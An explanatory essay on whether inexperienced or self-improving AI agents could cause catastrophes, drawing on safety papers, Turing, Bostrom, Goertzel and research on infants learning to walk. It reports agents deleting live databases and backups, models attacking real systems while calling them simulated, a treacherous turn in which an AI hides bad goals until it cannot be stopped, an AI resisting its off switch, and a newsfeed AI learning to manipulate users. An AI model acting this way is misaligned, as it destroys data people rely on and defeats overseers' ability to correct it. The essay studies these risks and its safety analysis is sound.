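# Early mistakes of self-improving AI: could an inexperienced agent cause a catastrophe, and how is its unpredictability assessed?

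## What an inexperienced agent is and what makes a mistake catastrophic

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, such as by running commands, sending messages or moving a robot arm. A self-improving agent also makes lasting changes to its own model, memory, tools or code that alter how it behaves afterwards. Either kind is inexperienced when it has little or no relevant experience of the setting it acts in. AI safety researchers study this early period because an agent that learns by acting must sometimes try things whose effects it cannot foresee, and some of those effects are permanent. There is no agreement on how bad the damage could get, how well it can be predicted or which precautions work.

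In 1948 and 1950, Alan Turing described a "child machine" that would start out ignorant and learn from training, reward and punishment, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. According to the same survey, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring pointed out in 2011 that irreversible actions expose such a learner to fatal errors.

### Observing, acting and trying something new

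Agents work in a loop. For example, an agent that operates a computer through a text terminal reads its instruction and whatever is on the screen, reasons about what to do, types a command, reads the output, and repeats the process until it finishes or gives up. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Most current agents choose actions using a large language model (LLM), which is trained on huge amounts of text and connected to tools and a memory.

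Feedback is what the agent gets back from its surroundings. It can be an error message, which the agent uses on the next turn and may then forget. In reinforcement learning, it is a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that rewarded actions become more frequent. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares this to operant conditioning in psychology.

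An agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes. Suppose a delivery agent knows one route that takes 20 minutes and has never driven another that would take 12. If it always picks the best route it knows, it will keep driving the 20-minute route. It may get better at driving that route, and somebody may tell it about the faster one, but to discover the faster one itself, it has to explore, which means taking an action partly to find out what the action does.

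*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's dilemma: an unexplored action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

In a video game, a mistake hardly matters because the programmer can reset the agent and its surroundings, leaving no trace of it. A sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching the outside world, offers similar protection. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends exploring in simulation when real side effects would be unacceptable, but adds that transferring what an agent learns there to production systems remains hard. Plaut and colleagues similarly object to training entirely in the laboratory, arguing that a sufficiently general agent will encounter something new once it leaves.

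Their alternative is to give the agent a mentor, a person or system it can ask what to do in the present situation. An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a way to tell when to ask. For this they assume local generalisation, meaning that what is right in one situation is nearly right in a similar one. The less the present situation resembles anything the agent has seen, the stronger the reason to ask. Theorists score such a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy (here the mentor's) over the same period.

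### Three kinds of inexperience

A blank learner starts with almost no knowledge and has to find out nearly everything by acting. This is the case closest to Turing's child. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in July 2026 that a truly general AI should find its own way like a baby, from actions, observations and rewards alone. According to a Chinese report of the talk, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), Sutton also conceded that nobody can build the proposed design yet. Investors are nonetheless funding learning by trial and error. Kahn reports that Ineffable Intelligence, a London company valued at $5 billion in April 2026, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. A blank learner could hardly do without something like this technique, which can also train agents that start with some knowledge.

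A trained model has learned a great deal, but the danger in an unfamiliar setting is that some of what it learned may be false there. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took terminal tasks that a model could already solve, looked for an unstated assumption behind the successful solution, such as a certain folder being writable, and changed the computer so that the assumption failed. They left the instruction and the grading the same. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one worked, and they did not tell the agents what had changed.

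Seven models attempted 140 such pairs from the easiest of three task collections. Their average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. GPT-5.5, the best on the originals, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the originals (94.5% against 92.7%) but much lower on the changed tasks (61.9% against 74.7%).

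Models that notice a change about equally often can still differ in how often they adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in roughly 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Models that adapted less well more often retried what had just failed. Relevant experience also helps. A small model trained on ordinary tasks solved 11.1% of the changed ones, and the same amount of training with changes in half of the tasks raised that to 27.6%.

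Singh and colleagues selected changes that break the known solution, so the drop shows how agents cope with such changes but does not show how often they will meet them. The experiment counts only unfinished tasks as failures and does not measure damage.

The remaining kind of inexperienced agent is one that has just changed itself. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's internal parameters and Σ is the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). They define self-improvement as a lasting change to θ or Σ that the agent brings about through its own activity. A saved skill counts because the agent runs it again on later tasks, but the running record of a conversation does not, because it normally disappears when the task ends.

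After such a change, the agent's track record, including any tests it passed, is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the change left the relevant behaviour alone. That may be hard to judge when the agent has a new tool or rewritten instructions. Sometimes the change is unintended. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note that when an agent summarises its own crowded working memory, the summary may silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". When an agent drifts into harmful behaviour through its own updates, researchers call this misevolution.

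Most current evidence concerns trained models in new settings and agents that have changed themselves. All 40 behavioural safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued test agents built on LLMs, and Ren and colleagues survey only agents built on large pretrained models. Knowledge about blank learners comes largely from proofs and small simulated worlds. Applying a finding about one kind of agent to another therefore requires an argument. For example, a coding agent was trained on text containing thousands of warnings about deleting databases. A blank learner starts without that information, but also without outdated habits that could cause mistakes in a new setting.

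### Irreparable errors and large-scale catastrophes

An action is irreversible if no available means can restore the earlier state. Whether it is irreversible depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. For example, deleting a file is irreversible unless another copy exists. Irreversible actions also set agents apart from chatbots. As Li and colleagues point out, a filter can stop a harmful sentence, but it cannot undo a deletion.

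Many irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a thank-you note. Irreparable errors are a narrower category, mistakes that no later good performance can make up for. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They call such errors "catastrophes", as other technical papers do, which can be confusing because in ordinary speech a catastrophe is much bigger than one car crash.

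A large-scale catastrophe is harm to a whole society or to humanity, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that causes a pandemic. Plaut and colleagues list bioterrorism and loss of control over AI alongside car crashes and medical errors. This is reasonable for their mathematics, since the learner can never make up for any of these losses. But proving that an inexperienced agent will make an irreparable error doesn't prove that it will endanger a society, because the error may only ruin the one folder the agent can reach. An error can cause harm on that scale only if the agent has access to dangerous systems, many copies make the same mistake, or the damage spreads by itself.

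### Five kinds of early error

Early mistakes come about in different ways, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another.

- The agent does not know what an action will do. Even looking can be risky: in some of the 60 small test worlds of *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), reading a record removes an option that the agent needs later, and nothing within the episode can undo the reading.
- The agent treats a new situation as a familiar one. A terminal agent saves its work to the usual folder, which on this machine is read-only, and keeps repeating the command.
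- The agent mistakes a real system for a test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models in a cybersecurity exercise had attacked real systems while describing them as simulated, though the company now blames biased reasoning and recklessness more than honest confusion.
- The agent causes side effects while pursuing its reward. A warehouse robot that earns points only for speed knocks stock off the shelves on its way past.
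- The agent keeps a bad lesson and repeats it. A coding agent saves a faulty routine as a skill and runs it in every later project.

An agent can mistake a real system for a simulated one, or a simulated system for a real one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined the written reasoning of several models in simulated environments. Most of the models wondered in more than half of their runs whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, but every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were not.

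### An agent told to free disk space

Imagine a company whose order database runs on a single server with a nearly full disk. An operator gives an agent administrator's rights and tells it to free some space. The agent's score is the number of gigabytes free at the end.

An inexperienced agent might delete a large storage volume that no program seems to be using, without knowing whether the command also deletes the backups kept on it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports a real case in which a single call removed a live database and backups on the same volume.

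Next it finds a directory called pg_xlog. On the machines it has seen before, anything with a name ending in "log" held old messages that nobody needed, so it empties the directory. But this server runs an old version of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and pg_xlog holds the write-ahead log, the record of changes that the database needs to recover after a crash. Humans have made the same mistake. depesz (2016), in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 10*, had heard "horror stories" of users who removed such directories when they ran short of disk space. Paquier eventually renamed the directory pg_wal to protect people tempted to delete everything ending in "log". According to the release notes, PostgreSQL's *Release 10* (2017), users had mistaken the contents for inessential log files and deleted them, "causing irrecoverable data loss". Renaming the directory is a simple safeguard, but it prevents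 only this particular confusion.

The agent then finds a folder marked as a test copy of the order files, in which some entries are links to the live files. It reasons that nothing in a test copy can matter and deletes the contents, including the live files behind those links. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer lost 48,218 working files in much this way in September 2026.

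By now the largest item left on the disk is an archive of customers' documents. The agent may identify the archive correctly, predict correctly what deletion will do, and still delete it, because its score measures only how much space is free. A better score or a rule against touching customers' data might prevent this error, but more knowledge of the server would not. A clean-up can free a lot of space and still be done badly. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes one that freed 700 GB by erasing a developer's own data, although the cause there was a faulty script and no reward was involved.

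Suppose, finally, that the agent has emptied pg_xlog but the database has not crashed yet and still answers queries. The disk has room and the score is high, so the agent saves a note that clearing pg_xlog is a safe way to gain space. It does the same on the next server and the one after that. If it shares its saved skills, other agents may do it too. When the operator discovers the problem, they can remove the note in moments with a rollback, which means going back to an earlier version of the agent or of the data it changed. Ren and colleagues observe that changes to an agent's scaffold are comparatively easy to reverse. But the operator can restore the missing database records only if somebody kept a copy out of the agent's reach.

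To judge the risk beforehand, the operator could have measured the agent's consistency and calibration. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task end in the same way. If the agent empties pg_xlog in four out of ten trials on a disposable copy of the server, an operator who ran only one trial could easily have missed the problem. Calibration is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success. Good results on either measure don't rule out harmful mistakes. An agent that empties pg_xlog in all ten trials is perfectly consistent. An agent that says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred deletions, and is right about ninety, is well calibrated but has still made ten wrong deletions.

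## The argument that childlike learners are unpredictable, and the dispute over whether that is dangerous

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the child machine to save labour in building a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty people might program such a computer by hand if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind, which he hoped would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it.

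The education would include rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning today. But rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, so Turing wanted a separate channel for orders in a symbolic language. Some of these orders would help the machine avoid logical errors without having to make them first, much as "Do not go too near the edge" keeps people from falling off cliffs.

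Turing expected a machine taught like a child to be hard to predict. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to foresee its behaviour to some extent. Nothing the machine learned would be completely certain, because then it could never be unlearned. Turing also recommended adding a random element. He gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (81). Counting up from 51 can waste a lot of time if the solutions are all far from the start, and guessing at random avoids this. A machine looking for behaviour that satisfies its teacher might also do better by trying things at random. Turing's discussion of learning machines did not consider what harm a wrong guess might do.

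### The case for a safe beginner

Sixty-five years later, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, accepted that such a machine would be unpredictable and argued that starting with a baby was still the best hope for safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle tasks and surroundings its designers never foresaw. They were answering people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety, a proposal for which they cite a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

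1. An AGI must cope with surroundings that its designers did not foresee, so it must be able to adapt.
2. The behaviour of an adaptive system depends on its experience as well as on its design.
3. The system will always be short of time, energy and knowledge, so it will make mistakes.
4. Therefore nobody can predict its behaviour over the medium or long term, even with the full source code, and nobody can prove it safe in advance.
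5. When its makers first switch it on, it has no experience, and it has only the resources and knowledge that they give it.
6. They can therefore watch it and intervene before it becomes a threat.
7. They also have great influence over what it learns, especially at the start.
8. Therefore the best hope for a safe AGI is to build it in a laboratory and educate it properly.

The argument about prediction is convincing. Two copies of one program can learn different habits from different teachers, and reading their shared code would not reveal which copy had learned what. But the conclusion about proof goes too far. A programmer cannot predict which move a learning chess program will make, but can prove that it will make only legal moves, because a separate routine rejects illegal ones.

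Bieger and colleagues argue that a beginner is harmless because of what it cannot do yet. A baby AGI could not charm its jailers or hide how clever it is, which is what people who doubt that a closed environment could hold an AGI usually imagine it doing. Its keepers should also easily notice if it were rapidly improving itself, acquiring computing power or learning about warfare. Even in the most grandiose predictions, they write, an AI does not go from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step.

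They add that an AI with hostile aims might hold back because it knew that it could fail and be destroyed as a result. This is less reassuring for an inexperienced agent, which may be badly calibrated and so not know how likely it is to fail.

A bigger difficulty is that today's agents were never babies in this sense. Bieger and colleagues wrote that a system would be able to acquire vast amounts of knowledge once it had learned to read and gained access to the internet. An agent built on a large language model can read before it takes its first action, and its operator may connect it to the internet the same day. Even if such an agent is inexperienced, nobody can count on it being weak. The argument fits a learner that starts with no knowledge much better, but nobody has yet built one with general abilities.

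### Experience-based AI

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA who worked with Thórisson, tried to turn the idea of raising an AI into a method, which he called experience-based AI (EXPAI). The usual alternative was to let a system change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) gives Steunebrink's three reasons for doubting that requiring proof could work.

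A proof about an agent's behavior starts from assumptions about the world, but designers can neither describe the world fully nor foresee where the agent will end up. If the agent meets something the assumptions left out, the proof may no longer apply.

Another comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that conditional for every P, since it would then prove falsehoods too. An agent that wants to replace itself with a successor that also relies on proofs has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. It may be able to do this if the successor uses a weaker proof system, but generally not if that system is as strong as its own. Each generation would therefore need a weaker proof system than the last, or the agent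 would have to stop requiring proof.

The last, practical reason is that the agent has to find a promising change before it can prove anything about it, and finding one takes either tremendous foresight or an impossibly long search.

These are good reasons not to make an agent prove every change to itself. They are weaker objections to a mathematician proving something about an agent from outside. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to such a proof, although the proof's assumptions still have to hold.

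Instead of asking for proof beforehand, Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, proposed five conditions that every self-change should meet:

- Fine-grained: the agent changes a little at a time.
- Additive: it adds something new and leaves what it already has in place.
- Tentative: it treats the addition as provisional.
- Rated over time: experience counts for or against the addition.
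- Revertible: the agent can take the addition out again.

Turing had a similar idea for a design he called the P-type machine. According to Proudfoot (2017), a "pain" signal cancelled the machine's tentative lines of code and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Steunebrink's agent would start from a small "seed" of code and grow under the supervision of teachers. After each stage, the teachers would test what it had understood and decide whether to go on, teach the same thing again or redesign the agent. The agent would also simulate an action before taking it.

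The agent that emptied pg_xlog saved a note that doing so was safe. Under the five conditions, the note would be provisional, and after the database crashed the agent would lower its rating and remove it. But the conditions cover only the agent's changes to itself, so they would not bring back the lost records. If the crash came three weeks later, the note would receive good ratings until then. Simulating the deletion first would help only if the simulation included the crash.

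Steunebrink did not expect people to be able to supervise such a system forever. He argued that whatever controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful, so an AI that outgrows humans and their tools would have to control itself. It could do so only if its ethical values had settled into stable constraints. This has to happen before the AI can use force or persuasion to stop somebody from pressing the off switch, a time limit he called the "deadline of control".

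The premise about power is doubtful, since a prison guard can hold a much stronger prisoner with a locked door. Even if it is true, the plan requires the agent's values to eventually become permanent, whereas its teachers can have any other change reversed if experience goes against it. The teachers must judge that the values are right before they have seen how the agent behaves when nobody can switch it off. If they are wrong, the stability of those values makes matters worse. Steunebrink names one working system of this general type, AERA, but reports no test of whether its values remain stable.

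### Unpredictable moves and bounded losses

A chess beginner can be harder to predict than a master. A strong player can often guess another strong player's move, because only a few moves are any good. A beginner might make almost any move, though the worst that can happen is that they lose the game.

Let A be the set of actions an agent can take, and let L(a) be the loss that results from action a. Predicting the agent means saying which a it will choose. The greatest loss it can cause is the maximum of L(a) over A, whether or not its choices are predictable, so something as predictable as a landmine can still be dangerous. Letting a beginner bet the family's savings on each game makes the possible loss far larger without making the beginner's moves any harder to guess.

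Unpredictability still matters because if nobody can say what an agent will do, nobody can dismiss a terrible action by saying that the agent would never choose it. Somebody has to remove that action from A or make it repairable. This is hard when the agent improves itself, because a new tool enlarges A, and even a single fact can. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) gives the example of a password that would let an AI out of the computer it started on.

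The beginner's lack of skill, which Bieger and colleagues rely on, does protect against elaborate plots but does very little to prevent blunders. Suppose a disaster takes twenty correct steps in a row and a beginner gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the sequence is about one in a million, whereas deleting a folder takes only one step. As the agent improves, it should blunder less, but it also becomes able to carry out long plans.

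### Good behaviour while weak

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI's behavior while it is weak may be no guide to what it will do once it is strong. In a passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians by mistake. Engineers make the systems smarter and the accidents become rarer, so people conclude from solid data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a sandbox. It behaves well, and better still as its intelligence increases, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this change a treacherous turn.

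In the best-known version of the danger, the AI has goals its makers would not like, understands that they would shut it down if they knew, and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. One reply, along the lines of *Safe Baby AGI*, is that a beginner could not keep up this deception.

In Bostrom's other version, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant and by earning money, so it does those things sincerely. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. There was no earlier lie to catch, so its makers could have found the flaw only by asking what else would satisfy the goal as they had written it.

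Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good goals only if an AI with bad goals would be less likely to show it. If both kinds of AI would pass 99 times out of 100, a pass doesn't change the odds that the AI has good goals. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, believe that young AIs with different aims would look much alike, because all of them, including a benevolent AI and one that cares only about making paperclips, would first need to survive and gather resources.

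Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, disagreed. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* quotes his view that for a system with limited resources, having human values would be much easier to learn than faking them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. Other writers turned this into a prediction called the "sordid stumble", that an AI with bad values will give itself away before it learns to deceive well. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* states Goertzel's position more formally, saying that an AGI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it those values interactively while its intelligence rises towards the human level. In an essay published by IEET, he applies the idea to minds of roughly human intelligence and not to radically superhuman ones, so it doesn't address the stage Bostrom worries about most.

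Stuart Armstrong and a co-author answered Goertzel with the example of a newsfeed. A company wants to show its users only unbiased stories, so it asks them to label stories as biased or unbiased and trains an AI to collect as many "unbiased" labels as possible. The users have biases, so the AI learns to choose stories that look unbiased to them. It might discover by trial and error that some people will label twenty stories unbiased if it puts one blatantly biased story among them for contrast. If the company rewards it for labels over a whole month, it can also learn which stories change people's views in a way that brings in more labels later. It begins with the most easily influenced users and gradually extends its methods to the rest. The AI never decides to start lying, so there is no clumsy first lie for anyone to notice.

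This is a strong reply to the claim that a beginner would give itself away, but the company might still notice. The deception works on people who look only at the labels, and a panel of independent reviewers could check the stories themselves. A commenter on the post suggested testing the AI more directly by putting it in a toy world with simulated people and seeing whether it manipulates them. This would catch an AI that merely follows its incentives, but it might miss one that recognises the toy world as a test, and current models sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested.

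According to the Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, which of the two predictions is right depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and whether robust abilities are easier to train than robust alignment (having the aims its makers intended). Many different tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, but very few reward it for having exactly human goals. This favours Bostrom's prediction, though it applies less to an agent whose teachers give it a lot of practice acting on particular values, as Goertzel proposed.

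### Mistakes made while self-improving

Bostrom describes a capable AI with the wrong goal. Turchin is more interested in accidents that might happen while an AI is changing itself.

A program can crash if it rewrites the code it is running, so a self-improving AI would be safer modifying a copy of itself. The original, or "parent", must then test the copy, its "child", for bugs, ability and whether it shares the parent's values, and must be able to switch it off if the tests go badly. The parent therefore faces the same AI safety problem that its human designers faced. The child may also inherit a damaged goal if the new design stores goals in a different form and an error occurs in the conversion. It would then have no reason to correct the error, because the faulty goal would be its own.

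Testing is the slowest part. The number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a more complex AI needs far more tests to uncover hidden failures. Turchin mentions a chess programmer who needs more than 10,000 games between the new and old versions of a program to be confident of an expected 1% improvement. Even this may be too few. If there are no draws, a new version exactly as good as the old one would still win at least 5,050 of 10,000 games about one time in six. Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, which may still be too high if a single failure is irreparable.

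Turchin distinguishes between gradual improvement, such as learning and adding small programs, and radical changes to an AI's basic design or goals, which could bring larger gains but are much less predictable. He expects a mature AI to prefer gradual improvement. A "young AI" that fears shutdown or has rivals would be more tempted to risk radical changes, and he thinks many would destroy themselves in the attempt. A young AI might also misunderstand people, since its model of the human mind could still be primitive.

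Steunebrink's conditions would forbid such gambles. But a developer in a hurry might not impose them, and even an agent that obeys them can surprise its makers. A small change to the code may have large effects, as the password example shows. Bieger and colleagues would answer that people should let an AI develop only as far as they are comfortable with. That advice is sensible if a laboratory controls the pace of development and knows what each change does.

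### Three routes to a large-scale catastrophe

A beginner's mistake might harm a whole society in three main ways, each of which requires several things to go wrong.

An inexperienced agent could cause a catastrophe most directly if somebody gave it control of a system on which many lives depend. It wouldn't need to be clever or hostile, because one wrong action could be enough. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss nuclear early warning, where decisions have to be made within minutes and computer errors have been a main cause of past near misses. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that an alarm reporting American missiles was false. An agent that had never met a false alarm might believe it. This would lead to war only if the agent's operators let its judgement trigger a launch or persuade the people who order one, and if no independent check could intervene in time.

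Access can also be indirect. Turchin and Denkenberger retell a story by the novelist Stanisław Lem about an AI that only gives advice. Asked to stop population growth, it recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate a dangerous pair of genes. The AI has no malice and is only looking for a way to meet the goal it was given. The story is far-fetched as a forecast, because it depends on millions of people following the advice and nobody testing the combination, but it shows that an agent can have great influence without being able to act on the world itself. Apart from this and a few other exceptions, Turchin and Denkenberger see little risk from an AI still in its initial confinement, which supports the view that access matters as much as ability.

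Bostrom and Turchin have in mind a catastrophe through rapid growth, in which an early error survives while the system becomes much more powerful, and by the time anyone notices, they cannot correct it. The error must let the growth continue. A bug that makes the agent stupid will probably stop it, whereas a wrong goal can leave the agent's abilities intact. The scenario also requires improvements that build on one another, enough computing power, and people who either don't see what is happening or can't stop it.

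Turchin guesses that learning and better rules for thinking might make a confined AI 10 to 1,000 times more capable, even though it could not add hardware and would find it hard to rewrite its code or copy itself. For an unconfined AI, he lists about thirty kinds of improvement, assumes that each doubles its ability, and multiplies them to get 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the gains multiply. If only ten of them did and the rest added nothing, the total would be about 1,000. Turchin presents his figures as guesses, and they are too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

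An AI would also have to know which of its changes were improvements. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI still did this poorly, and that Anthropic's developers used AI to write more than 80% of their code but had to check it line by line. Yang, a researcher the magazine interviewed, called verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Poor verification makes an explosive takeoff less likely, because an AI that can't tell good changes from bad may get stuck after the first round. But it also makes an agent more likely to keep a bad change, and many smaller disasters could begin that way.

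The remaining route is copying, in which many instances of an agent share a flaw, perhaps because they run the same model or download the same saved skill, and all make the same mistake before anyone can warn the others. Suppose that 10,000 agents each face a decision that has a 1% chance of going badly wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 will fail, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If they instead share one flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered in all of them at once, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the failure rate that a test of a single agent would measure, but the worst case with a shared flaw is about 100 times larger than the usual number of independent failures.

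Even then, losing 10,000 folders would not be a social catastrophe unless the copies had access to something important and the damage either spread faster than people and backups could repair it or disabled them. Turchin and Denkenberger describe how a computer virus with some AI in it might attack power, transport and food production, but they think an attack on a single domain would fall short of human extinction. They count only extinction or the end of civilisation as a global catastrophe, so damage below their threshold could still devastate a society. They also expect defenders to cope better if such viruses appear gradually. Their worst cases involve a deliberate attacker, so they are weaker evidence about mistakes. An operator who updates a few agents first and waits before updating the rest can avoid much of the risk from a shared flaw, provided that the flaw becomes apparent during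 the wait.

These routes can combine. Copies that each have limited access can have much more together, and growth can give an agent access that nobody intended it to have. The access route requires the fewest new abilities, so a beginner could take it from the start if people were careless enough to allow it.

### Why some researchers build these systems anyway

Jeff Clune, a researcher who recently co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, works on self-improving AI although he describes its risks as "tremendous". He has studied open-ended algorithms, which keep generating new solutions without a fixed end point. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he warns that these algorithms are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

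Clune's first defence is that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and help to protect the environment, and that the good will probably outweigh the harm. He gives no estimate of either, so a reader who thinks an irreparable disaster is likely has little reason to change their mind. He also thinks that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, and that it's better if the builders include people who care about safety. But even if the technology is inevitable, another well-funded company could make it arrive sooner. His involvement makes the world safer only if his safety work reduces the risk by more than his company increases it by speeding up the race.

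His most specific argument is that self-improvement can help with safety. Clune and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in advanced models so that developers can fix them. One of these, Rainbow Teaming, generates a wide variety of prompts designed to make a model misbehave. This resembles the pressure tests that Steunebrink wanted teachers to conduct, but a machine can run far more of them. It could expose the newsfeed's manipulation or the agent's mistake about pg_xlog before release, if the search happened to create the right situation and had a way to detect the harm. It would be much less useful against a system that behaves well only while it is weak.

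## How children survive their own exploration

Turing compared a learning machine to a child, and Bieger and colleagues later did the same. The comparison is reassuring because children make mistakes all day and nearly all of them survive to adulthood. Infants learning to walk are a good group in which to study how children do this, because psychologists can count their mistakes.

### Learning to walk

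Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, and her team filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months who were free to do as they liked. The team filmed more than 130 in a playroom and another 15 at home, according to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*. The videos ran for 15 to 60 minutes, as Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day* reports, and the researchers counted the steps and falls in them. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, found an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. The Daily Mail's figure of 102 falls a day is the hourly number multiplied by six.

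Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, report that 12-month-olds who have just started walking fall 32 times an hour, while experienced crawlers of the same age fall 17 times. But the new walkers also cover about three times the distance, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each group moved.

These falls do very little harm. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that because infants are short, light and slow, their falls involve one-eighteenth of the energy they would at an adult's size and speed. Infants also grab furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands, and they mostly land on something padded. They are usually playing again within two seconds. About 3% of infants have a fall that needs medical attention, and three in a million die from one. A toddler who falls 100 times a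 day falls about 3,000 times in a month, so even if we count only one month of falls, roughly one fall in 100,000 needs a doctor.

Yet Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda also call falling a leading cause of injury and death in toddlers. The two claims are compatible because the serious injuries come mainly from falls off balconies, down stairs and from other heights. The same loss of balance that does little harm on a carpet can be fatal on a balcony.

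Younger babies, who often fall from furniture, do worse. *Anthropo-Mechanical Cradles*, a review of research on cradles, describes a survey of the parents of 11,644 babies up to six months old. The parents reported 3,357 falls, just over half of them off a bed or couch. Visible injuries followed 14% of the falls, and 21 falls, about one in 160, caused concussion or a broken bone. The true rate of these serious injuries is probably lower, since parents are likely to forget harmless falls.

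### Whether caution carries over

Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, tested whether babies who have learned not to lean too far while sitting stay careful when they start to crawl. The 19 nine-month-olds in the study had on average 104 days' experience of sitting and 45 of crawling. Adolph put each baby at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and adjustable up to 90 cm wide, with a toy on the other side and an experimenter standing by to catch the baby. She first found the widest gap each baby could usually manage in each posture (on average 27 cm sitting and 10 cm crawling), then offered wider ones.

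The babies judged the gaps well when sitting and fell on only 19% of the risky trials, but the same babies fell on 61% when crawling. Six of them tried to crawl across every gap, including the 90 cm one. The babies disliked falling but learned little from it. When Adolph offered them the gap they had just fallen into, they tried again 88% of the time.

Adolph had earlier followed infants for months, testing them on a walkway with an adjustable slope. New crawlers went headfirst down slopes that were far too steep. After weeks of practice, they slid down these slopes or refused to go. When they learned to walk, they walked straight down the slopes they had learned to avoid. Their judgement improved again, but no faster than the first time. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda add that when experimenters placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants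 stood up, walked over the edge and fell.

Adolph argues that each posture uses different muscles and has a different point of balance, so babies must relearn what their bodies can do in each new posture. If they had simply become afraid of heights, they should have been careful in every posture.

Mothers' warnings often fail to stop new walkers from trying dangerous drops. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) asked mothers either to encourage their infants to go over a drop or to discourage them. Ten of the 30 infants had been walking for only about six weeks. At drops 6 cm beyond what they could manage, these beginners tried to walk over the edge on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 64% when their mothers warned them. With so few infants, the difference between those figures means little, but both are high. At a 90 cm drop, warnings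 reduced attempts from 45% to 30%. Experienced crawlers of the same age never tried the risky drops when their mothers warned them.

Karasik and colleagues suggest that the beginners fail to recognise that they don't know what to do. Experienced walkers can recognise it, and when researchers put 18-month-olds in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, the children began to take their mothers' advice even on shallow slopes. The beginners' failure is a problem for any plan that relies on an agent to ask a mentor when it is unsure, because the agent that most needs help may be the least likely to ask.

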